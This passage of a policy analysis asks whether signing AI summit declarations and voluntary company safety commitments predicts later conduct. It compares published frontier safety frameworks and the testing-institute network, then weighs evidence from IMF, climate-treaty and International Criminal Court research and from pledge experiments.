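Some of these companies may have thought they had little to write about, since the commitments concern frontier models and not every signatory builds them, but they knew that when they signed.

### What the frameworks contain

Graders mostly found the published frameworks weak. The Midas Project gave its top mark, a B-, to Anthropic and an F to six companies.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent (Cohere) to 34 percent (Anthropic), with a median of 18 percent. The standard was demanding, because those industries have had decades to develop their practices. A company that matched the best of the 12 frameworks on every criterion would score 54 percent, so most could improve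 a lot without developing new practices.

The frameworks are weakest on what a rival developer would most want to know. All 12 companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept. Most hedged major steps like pausing development with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", and several measured their risk relative to competitors. If every company tolerates whatever its rivals tolerate, they can all lower their standards together without breaking their own frameworks.

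Stelling and colleagues scored what companies wrote. A company may behave better or worse than its document suggests, and outsiders often can't tell which. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 have committed to commissioning outside reviews of whether they follow their frameworks, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*.

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a red line. The promise to stop if risks could not be controlled was a central part of the Seoul commitments.

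Anthropic and OpenAI have each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time on verifiable terms. In a threshold model, this is a group in which everyone waits for someone else to go first. The companies may sincerely want a joint pause, but signing at Seoul evidently did not convince them that their rivals would hold back.

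The commitments did give critics specific grounds for complaint. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report, and Fortune (2025) compared this with the commitments the company had signed in Seoul. The next month, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking the same commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without key safety information (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). The activist group PauseAI published the lawmakers' letter.

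### Promises to the White House

Companies' earlier promises to the American government offer a comparison. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) studied eight commitments that the Biden administration obtained from 16 companies. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous capabilities, protecting their weights from theft, and watermarking AI-generated content.

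Wang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. A company scored 1 on an indicator if it had published enough evidence by the end of 2024 that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 percent and 11 of them scored zero.

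A company that kept its commitments but published nothing scored zero, even though only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. The scores therefore don't show that companies break about half their promises. Companies have a good reason not to describe in detail how they guard their model weights, so the 17 percent could reflect secrecy as well as neglect. Apple also had only five months between signing and the cutoff.

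The study can't show whether signing changed anything either, because it scored only companies that had signed and took no measurements from before the commitments. Early signers tended to score higher, as did the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all of which scored at least 60 percent. These companies may already have been doing most of what the commitments called for before they signed.

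Compliance with the Seoul commitments is partly easier to measure because they called for a public document. Anyone can check that Mistral has not published a framework, whereas internal practices, such as how Apple protects its models, can't be confirmed from outside the company.

### The network of testing institutes

For governments, the closest equivalent to a framework is an AI safety institute. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) counted seven jurisdictions with one by October 2024. Britain had committed £100 million to its institute until 2030 and Canada C$50 million, while the American institute had $10 million for 2024 and 2025. The British, American and Japanese institutes had no regulatory powers.

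In November 2024 these bodies formed an international network. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator (UK government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*).

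The list of signers of the Seoul leaders' declaration was a good guide to who would join the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Eight of the ten countries on it are members, and the other two, Germany and Italy, belong to the EU, which is itself a member. Kenya is the only member that was not on the list, and it signed the ministers' statement the next day.

The Paris list was a poor guide to membership by comparison. Only seven of the 58 countries that signed the Paris statement belong to the network, while the two best-known refusers, the United States and Britain, both do. The network formed three months before the Paris summit, so the Paris signatures can't have affected who joined at the start. But refusing to sign didn't mean that either country was leaving joint work on testing, and Britain became the network's coordinator ten months after the summit.

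The American case is less clear. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) still listed the United States as a member in July 2026, when the network met in Seoul and completed its first guide to best practice. But membership doesn't show how much work the American institute does for the network. The network's new name may have made staying easier for an administration that dislikes talk of AI safety, though the British government attributed the change to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

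China signed at Bletchley and in Paris but is not in the network. Neither text required signatories to join, so China has not broken a promise, and the members may never have invited it. Araujo and colleagues noted that a separate Chinese AI Safety Network had published little about its work and seemed to have few links to the government.

### American, British and Chinese conduct elsewhere

The American refusal to sign in Paris was a better guide to how the United States would act at the United Nations than its signature in New Delhi. It went on to oppose the 2025 resolution on military AI, the November 2026 draft on AI governance and the scientific panel mentioned in the Paris statement.

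The United States and Britain have not ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention, but the EU is the only signatory that has, so this reveals little about either country.

At home, the American government has gone well beyond anything in the summit declarations. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 model within days of its release, citing national security, according to the Future of Life Institute. In August, the White House said it had finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models but did not disclose the document, the tests or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). A secret framework might make models safer, but other governments can learn very little from it about what Washington would accept in a joint one.

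The United States has also sought public promises from companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and company representatives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

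This deadline resembles the Seoul one, but it could fill a gap the Seoul commitments left. Seven of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored zero on internal audit. A company can hire an auditor on time and still show the auditor little of value. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raised this concern about outside evaluators the week before the accord.

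Chinese conduct is harder to compare because much of it happens through domestic regulation. The Future of Life Institute describes rules that require AI providers to remove unlawful content, retrain their models where necessary and report incidents to the authorities. Unlike the Seoul commitments, these duties are binding, but they are mainly about controlling information and do not specifically address catastrophic risks. A non-binding Chinese framework encourages international sharing of information about AI risks. None of the three Chinese companies that signed in Seoul had published a safety framework by November 2025.

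Meanwhile, the United States and China have begun to deal with each other directly. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) went to participants in a policy dialogue in July. Two months later, the US government announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The channel is closer to an accident register than anything the two governments have signed at a summit, but only they would use it.

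A bilateral channel can clarify what Washington and Beijing expect of each other, but it helps everyone else much less. After the two presidents met again in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reports that neither side's written statement included this. Other governments therefore have only Bessent's account of what China agreed to.

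### Signatures compared with conduct

Some signers acted afterwards and some did not, and the same is true of those who refused to sign. The table includes one text from outside the summits, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, because Meta publicly declined to sign it. Signatories of the code must give the EU a safety framework.

| | Did related work | Did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signed | Twelve companies signed the Seoul commitments and published frameworks. Canada, France and Japan signed the Paris statement and belong to the testing network. | Mistral and Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments but had published no framework by June 2026. Ministers in Seoul hoped for proposals on shared risk thresholds by the Paris summit, but the Paris statement contained none. |
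| Refused | Britain declined the Paris statement and became coordinator of the testing network. Meta declined the EU code but published a framework. | The United States declined the Paris statement and voted against the UN scientific panel it mentioned. |

The United States could also go in the same cell as Britain, since it has stayed in the testing network. Its refusal to sign correctly predicted its conduct on one project but not on another. Mistral is also hard to place, because it signed the EU code as well as the Seoul commitments and may have given European regulators a framework that the public hasn't seen.

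DeepSeek and Alibaba neither signed the Seoul commitments nor published frameworks. They would fit the last cell if they had declined an invitation, but they may never have been invited.

### The charge that summits are pageantry

Critics of the summits say that governments and companies gain goodwill from promises that nobody enforces. Jimmy Pham of the Midas Project warned in February 2025 against companies "profiting from the reputational benefits" of promises they don't keep. Wang and colleagues argued that voluntary commitments in general can create the illusion that a company is taking significant action when it has changed nothing.

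Eight of the 20 Seoul signatories failed to publish the one document they had clearly promised, and they faced little more than bad grades. The governments' vaguer declarations are open to the same criticism.

Defenders can point to the institutes, the scientific reports and the company frameworks. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) described at least 12 frameworks, and a new edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), followed in February 2026. Some laws now rely on the frameworks, which a voluntary pledge helped create. According to Stelling and colleagues, California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own.

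These results are more than pageantry, but some of them might have come about without any signatures.

The institutes have the weakest connection to signing. Britain announced the taskforce that became its institute in April 2023, more than six months before governments agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. Araujo and colleagues wrote that the process leading up to Bletchley heavily influenced the first three institutes, and that the first two summits were important occasions for announcing news about them. A minister about to attend a summit has a reason to bring an announcement even if there is nothing to sign.

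Governments needed a meeting to commission the scientific report, but they probably did not need a declaration. The British chair's summary of the Bletchley summit records their support for the report.

The company frameworks are the best evidence that a signature can matter. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted theirs before Seoul, as Ritchie and colleagues note, so signing can't explain those three. But at least seven of the 12 frameworks appeared between January and May 2025, around the February deadline, and no more followed that year. That pattern is hard to explain without the deadline.

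The deadline may have affected when companies published more than whether they did. Three frameworks appeared in roughly the eight months before the Seoul summit. At that pace, about seven more would have appeared by the end of 2025, and nine actually did. This rough comparison may understate the effect of the commitments, because the keenest companies probably published first, and the pace would have slowed without the commitments.

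The Future of Life Institute's index also allows a comparison with companies that didn't sign, but only two of its nine companies are in that group. Neither had published a framework, while five of the seven signatories had. If publishing had nothing to do with signing, a gap like that would still appear by chance one time in six. Nationality fits the data slightly better, since none of the three Chinese companies had published a framework and five of the other six had. Among the four companies without one, signatories and non-signatories got the same grades for safety frameworks. Z.ai, which signed, and Alibaba, which didn't, both got a D-, while Mistral, which signed, and DeepSeek, which didn't, both got an F.

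Newer versions of the frameworks are weaker evidence that the Seoul commitments had an effect, because companies now have legal reasons to write them. xAI (2025) stated that its December framework complies with California's law. That law can't explain the frameworks published in early 2025, since California did not pass it until September. But some companies may already have been preparing for the EU's rules for general-purpose models, which took effect in August.

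## Evidence from climate and criminal-court treaties

Companies that signed the Seoul commitments published safety frameworks more often than companies that didn't, but the signers may already have been more willing to do so. Researchers who study treaties also have to separate the effect of signing from prior willingness, though they have decades of records instead of a few summits. One of their most detailed arguments about this problem concerns a rule on foreign payments.

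### What accepting an IMF rule changed

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments and monitors their economic policies, lets each member decide when to accept Article VIII of its founding treaty. Members that accept it promise not to restrict payments abroad for things like imports and interest. They can never withdraw this promise, but they can break it, and the IMF rarely punishes them for doing so.

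Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, used yearly records for 133 countries to compare those that had accepted the article with those that had not. After allowing for economic conditions, Simmons estimated that a country with recent restrictions had an 87 percent chance of restricting payments if it had not accepted the article, and a 69 percent chance if it had. The gap peaked at about 27 percentage points two years after a country's last restriction. After five years it was about two points, because by then few countries in either group went back to restrictions.

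Simmons's explanation was reputation. Investors watch whether a government keeps a public legal promise, so breaking one costs more than reversing an ordinary policy.

But a gap like this can appear even if signing has no effect. Suppose 50 of 100 countries are determined to open their economies and restrict payments 20 percent of the time, while the other 50 do so 80 percent of the time. If 40 of the determined countries sign and only 10 of the others do, signers will restrict payments 32 percent of the time and non-signers 68 percent. The groups differ by 36 points even though signing changed no country's conduct. Simmons controlled for many economic differences, but no one can measure determination directly, and she acknowledged in a footnote that the analysis did not correct for this kind of selection.

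*Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) used the same data to examine what countries did before they signed. The share of future signers with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent, starting about four years before they accepted the article. In those four years they already behaved like signers. This fits IMF practice, since staff encouraged countries to remove their restrictions and usually urged them to sign only afterwards.

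Von Stein then jointly estimated which countries sign, how signers behave, and how non-signers behave, allowing for hidden factors that affect both the decision to sign and later conduct. Among signers, the hidden factors that made signing more likely also made restrictions less likely. After accounting for these factors, von Stein found that signing lowered the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country lifted them, and by almost nothing after that. Selection accounted for between 31 and 95 percent of the effect that the standard method had found, depending on how long a country had been free of restrictions.

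### The reply to von Stein

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, accepted that selection was a problem but disputed nearly everything else. A treaty can attract countries that already mean to comply and still hold them to it when circumstances change. A government might also change its policies to comply before signing because it knows that breaking its promise would be embarrassing, in which case the earlier improvement is partly an effect of the treaty.

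They also found that von Stein's model of who signs included a marker for the years after signing. This marker perfectly predicts that a country has signed, so this type of model can't produce reliable estimates with the marker included.

Their most damaging test reran von Stein's model without its correction for hidden selection. If selection explained the small effect, the estimate should have returned to roughly what Simmons first reported. One year after a country's last restriction, the estimate rose only from 12.9 to 16.4 points. Most of the difference between the two studies therefore came from other choices, especially how each allowed for the time since a country's last restriction.

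Simmons and Hopkins then tried a simpler approach, pairing countries that signed with non-signers that had the same record of restrictions over the previous four years and similar economies, trade policies and political systems.

| Study | When | Reduction in the chance of restrictions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simmons | Two years after the last restriction | 27 points |
| Von Stein | First year free of restrictions | 13 points |
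| Von Stein | Second year free of restrictions | Almost none |
| Simmons and Hopkins | Year of signing | 17.7 points (95% interval −0.7 to 35.6) |
| Simmons and Hopkins | Year after signing | 24.2 points (95% interval 3.9 to 43.1) |

The matched result is the easiest to defend, but its range is very wide, and matching countries on what researchers can observe doesn't remove differences they can't. Only 42 to 47 of the 66 signers had a good enough match to be included. In one typical set of matches, the share of the time that signers had restrictions fell only from 70.5 to 65.9 percent before they signed. These were not the countries behind von Stein's steep decline. Both studies may be roughly right, if many countries had reformed before signing and others did so when they signed. Even then, some of the change in the year of signing could have been a condition of signing, because the IMF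 generally didn't let countries sign while they still had restrictions. In a later review, Simmons called the available methods for dealing with selection "highly imperfect".

A list of signatories can help a government judge who will take part in a joint project even if signing changed nobody's conduct, so the dispute matters less for this purpose than it seems. Von Stein made a similar point about Article VIII, whose entry requirements kept out many countries that would have broken it. Meeting such requirements is a costly signal of the kind Martin modelled.

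Summit hosts usually want as many signatories as possible, whereas the IMF discouraged countries from signing until they were ready. Researchers could also check every year whether a country restricted payments, but nobody could produce a comparable record of whether a government had cooperated on AI "as appropriate". A similar study of AI should at least start measuring several years before a government signs.

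Simmons also found that a ten-percentage-point rise in the share of a region's countries that had accepted the article went with a 31 percent rise in the rate at which the remaining countries accepted it. The pattern held after Simmons allowed for economic conditions and the general rise in acceptance over time. Simmons attributed it to competition for trade and investment, which a country could lose if its neighbours looked more reliable, although the pattern also resembles a threshold model. A country risks little trade or investment by not signing a summit declaration, so signatures should spread less readily than acceptance of the article did.

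### The American withdrawals from the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement on climate change, which 195 countries adopted in 2015, resembles a summit declaration in that each country chooses its own emissions target, although members must submit targets and report on them. On 1 June 2017, President Trump announced that the United States would leave.

Other large emitters mostly responded by restating their support. In Duck of Minerva's *Duck Forum on Paris Withdrawal*, the political scientist Jessica Green noted that the EU, China and Russia had already done so. She expected the withdrawal to unite the other big emitters, though it might embolden some laggards. China had urged all signatories to stay in even before Trump took office, according to the Lowy Institute's *How Trump may have helped climate cause*.

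These statements did not bind governments to act, and staying in the agreement bound them only loosely. No other country followed the United States out during Trump's first term, but a government could stay in with a weak target or miss a strong one. To find out whether the withdrawal reduced other countries' efforts, researchers would need to know what those countries would have done without it.

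The announcement was also not final, because the agreement's rules prevented the United States from formally leaving until 4 November 2020, the day after the next presidential election. Climate Strategies' *Assessing the US retreat from the Paris Agreement* argues that this delay weakened the announcement's short-term signal. President Bush's earlier refusal to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, by contrast, had taken effect immediately.

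Experts disagreed about what would follow the US exit from the Paris agreement. Urpelainen and Van de Graaf argued in *United States non-cooperation and the Paris agreement* that the exit did not undermine other countries' pledges, because domestic politics now drove climate policy. They worried more about the loss of American money for poorer countries. Others named Turkey, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia as the most likely to leave next. Luke Kemp thought the agreement might do better without a reluctant United States.

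### Simulating the effect on other countries

*How US withdrawal might influence cooperation under the Paris climate agreement* (Sælen, Hovi and colleagues, 2020) presents a computer model of 162 actors, one of which is the EU. Every five years, each actor sets a target based on what it would do on its own and on what it thinks others have promised and delivered. The strength of the second influence, called reciprocity, runs from 0 to 1. At 0.5, an actor that sees others do one point more will do half a point more itself.

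An example much simpler than their model shows why this number matters so much. Suppose ten equal countries would each cut emissions by 2 percent on their own, and each adds to that its reciprocity times the average cut of the other nine. Then suppose one country permanently stops cutting.

| Reciprocity | Cut by each country when all take part | Cut by each of the other nine after one stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
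| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 3.6% |
| 0.9 | 20% | 10% |

If countries don't reciprocate, a refusal affects only the country that refuses, but if they reciprocate strongly, each of the others halves its effort. Strong reciprocity therefore helps countries achieve much more together but also makes them vulnerable to a single refusal.

Sælen and colleagues found this pattern in the full model. They compared a United States that stayed in with one that started cutting emissions four years late, after one Trump term, and one that started ten years late, after two. The delay did limited damage when countries ignored each other. With very high reciprocity, a ten-year American delay pushed back the date of zero global emissions by about ten years. In one optimistic scenario, after about 20 years the effect on other countries' emissions was larger than the effect on America's own. An American withdrawal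 also did more damage when countries put more trust in the reviews of each other's conduct.

They ran more than a million combinations of assumptions. The table gives the percentage that kept warming within their more generous estimate of the limit for 2°C.

| | United States stays | Four-year delay | Ten-year delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Countries never weaken their targets | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
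| Countries may weaken them | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.08 |

These percentages aren't probabilities, because nobody knows how likely each combination is. More importantly, Sælen and colleagues had no data from which to estimate reciprocity. They also left out negative values, which would mean that countries do more when others do less, as many economic models of climate policy predict. So the simulation shows how much harm a withdrawal would do if countries respond to each other as the model assumes, but it can't show that the withdrawal lowered anyone's effort.

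### After the second withdrawal

Trump withdrew the United States from the Paris Agreement again in 2025, early in his second term. Hermine Van Coppenolle argued that this need not cripple the agreement and could even make the remaining members more engaged. Testing this will take time, because countries' emissions reports usually describe emissions from two or more years earlier.

The second withdrawal should have surprised other governments less than the first, so it gave them less reason to revise their view of Trump. They may have learned more from it about the United States. When a country joins, leaves, rejoins and leaves again, its next signature is less reassuring, whoever is president when it signs.

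American refusals could matter more in AI than in climate policy. In the simulation, a country's influence depends on its share of world emissions, and other countries can cut their own emissions whatever Washington does, but they can't test an American company's unreleased model without access to it. A joint testing project without the United States would lose much of its value even if no other government changed its mind about joining.

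Sprinz, Sælen and colleagues (2017), in *The effectiveness of climate clubs under Donald Trump*, modelled small groups of countries that cooperate outside the Paris Agreement. In the model, a lack of American leadership held these clubs back considerably, but whether the United States was a potential follower or a laggard mattered less. If AI is similar, a reluctant American signature would add little to a small group that needed a leader.

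### Members of a court under American pressure

The International Criminal Court shows that an institution can attract members even when great powers oppose it. *Credible Commitments and the International Criminal Court* (Simmons and Danner, 2009) points out that more than half the world's states joined within eight years of the first ratification in 1999, despite opposition from the United States, Russia, China and India, and some opposition from France. The court can investigate crimes in a member country without those countries' participation. Testing frontier AI models without the United States and China would be much harder.

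The United States did not join the International Criminal Court, and it also asked both members and non-members to sign side agreements promising not to surrender Americans to the court. For a member, refusing to sign was the way to keep its earlier commitment to the court.

Kelley (2007), in *Who Keeps International Commitments and Why?*, studied why some governments signed and others did not. American power and threats of military sanctions explained part of the pattern. But many governments that refused stressed the moral value of the court, and those with a strong rule of law at home stressed the importance of keeping their word. Cotton and Odongo (2007) asked what allows some states to withstand such pressure.

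These governments risked losing something by refusing, which makes their stated reasons easier to believe, though such reasons can be insincere. Simmons's study of the IMF rule also gives those reasons some support. Among countries that had accepted Article VIII, those with a strong rule of law were much less likely to break it, while democracy by itself made no clear difference.

The court's members had a legal duty to cooperate with it, and the side agreements put that duty in question. A signatory of an AI declaration has no such duty to cite. If Washington asked signers of the Paris Call not to publish test results on American models, they could agree and call the results "sensitive", a word the Call leaves undefined. Kelley's study is good evidence that an American refusal doesn't automatically lead other states to refuse, but much weaker evidence of whether governments would defend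 a vague promise under pressure.

### Whether pledges raise contributions or only promises

Promises are easier to separate from conduct in a laboratory. In *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg 2016), 195 German students played a game in groups of five. Each player had five black chips worth 10 cents each and fifteen red chips worth €1 each, and could keep them or contribute them to the group. Every contributed chip paid 5 cents to each of the five players. If the group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, each player lost €20. Each chip above 50 lowered the chance of that loss by two percentage points.

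Beyond the fiftieth chip, each red chip gave every player 5 cents plus 40 cents' worth of protection. The group as a whole therefore gained €2.25, but the owner got back only 45 cents of the €1.

The players first chose a group target, then pledged an amount, and then contributed in two rounds. Neither the target nor the pledge was binding. In three of the four versions, players also graded each other after the pledges, between the two rounds, or at the end. The grades did not affect anyone's earnings.

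On average, players pledged less than their target required and contributed less than they pledged. Grading raised targets and pledges more clearly than it raised contributions. Contributions rose most when players knew that the grades would come at the end. They were 19 percent higher than without grading, a difference on the edge of statistical significance, and the average risk of losing the €20 fell from 84 to 62 percent. The other two versions of grading had no significant effect on contributions.

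Pledges still helped predict what players would give. Players who pledged little almost always gave little, while those who pledged a lot only sometimes gave a lot. A low pledge was therefore a more reliable signal than a high one. Similarly, a state's refusal to sign a declaration can be more informative than a signature.

The experiment also measured expectations by paying players €1 for correctly guessing what the others would give. Players expected about half a chip more from the others for each extra chip the others pledged on average, and gave about three quarters of a chip more for each extra chip they expected. Multiplying these two figures suggests that an extra chip pledged by the others went with roughly 0.4 of a chip in extra contributions. This is the clearest evidence here that public promises work by changing what people expect of each other.

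This is still only a correlation, because Barrett and Dannenberg did not assign pledges at random. Players made pledges in all four versions of the experiment, so it tests the effect of grading and can't show what would have happened without pledges.

When players graded each other between the two rounds, the grades depended on what people had given so far and hardly at all on what they had promised. At the end, if two players had given the same amount, the one who had pledged more got a worse grade. Free riding in the first round was also very damaging, as other players responded by giving less. The least successful groups had an average of 1.66 players who gave five chips or fewer in that round, compared with 0.09 in the most successful groups.

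Governments at an AI summit can see much less of each other's contributions than the players could. The players knew exactly how many chips everyone had given, but a ministry may not know whether another country's institute has shared any test results. Pledges could therefore have more influence than they did in the game, since governments have less conduct to judge, but a false pledge is also safer to make. As in Charness's experiment, the players were students, who are a poor stand-in for foreign ministries.

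### What the public wants when other countries hold back

The simulation of the American withdrawal depended on how strongly countries respond to each other. Tingley and Tomz (2013), in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, looked for that kind of response in public opinion and found little. In a 2009 survey of the United States and 12 European countries, an average of 79 percent of people said their country (or European countries together) should do as much as possible about climate change even if others did less. The other 21 percent wanted to do no more than others.

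A World Bank survey of 16 countries, most of them developing, asked people whether their country should act on climate change if other countries agreed to act, and whether it should if they didn't. On average, 86 percent wanted their country to act in either case. Just 8 percent wanted it to act only if others agreed to, and 3 percent wanted it to act only if others didn't.

If governments followed these opinions, reciprocity would be weak and one country's refusal would have little effect on the others. But respondents can agree that their country should do "as much as it can" without giving anything up. A government that has to raise fuel prices may care more about what its competitors are doing. Later survey experiments in China and the United States, reported in *Domestic provision of global public goods* (Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer, 2022), found that other countries' behaviour did affect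 public opinion, but that the effect depended on circumstances.

Whether a pledge is conditional seems to matter too. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, 2023) reports three experiments across ten high-emitting countries, in which a government's pledge raised support for ambitious policy abroad only if it was unconditional. This suggests that offers to pause AI development if everyone else does may not win over foreign voters, although they could still be useful in negotiations.

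A country's own signature may have more effect at home. Tingley (2019), in *International Commitments and Domestic Opinion*, reported American survey experiments on the Paris Agreement's voluntary targets. Support for emissions controls was much higher when people considered a scenario in which the United States had joined. Of the agreements in these studies, this one is the most like a summit declaration, because its targets were not binding. However, most people already had some idea of what cutting emissions involves, while far fewer would know what their government had promised in New Delhi.

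### Naming and shaming

People who would not lower their own country's effort may still want to punish other countries. Tingley and Tomz found considerable support for economic sanctions on heavy polluters and for criticising them in international meetings, particularly if they were breaking a treaty. A signature could therefore matter by giving critics a commitment to cite.

In *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance* (2022), Tingley and Tomz asked Americans how they reacted when foreign countries criticised the United States over the Paris Agreement. The criticism raised support for compliance, and raised it more when the United States had done part of what it promised than when it had done everything or nothing.

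In a survey of more than 800 people involved in climate negotiations, 77 percent approved of using shaming and 57 percent expected it to have a substantial effect, according to UC San Diego's *Naming and shaming can be effective to get countries to act*. Their experience gives their expectations some weight, but neither study measured a change in emissions.

Critics have to show which part of a promise is missing before they can shame a government for keeping only some of it. With a climate target, they can compare the number promised with the number achieved. Most AI declarations give them nothing to compare, though the Seoul company commitments are an exception.
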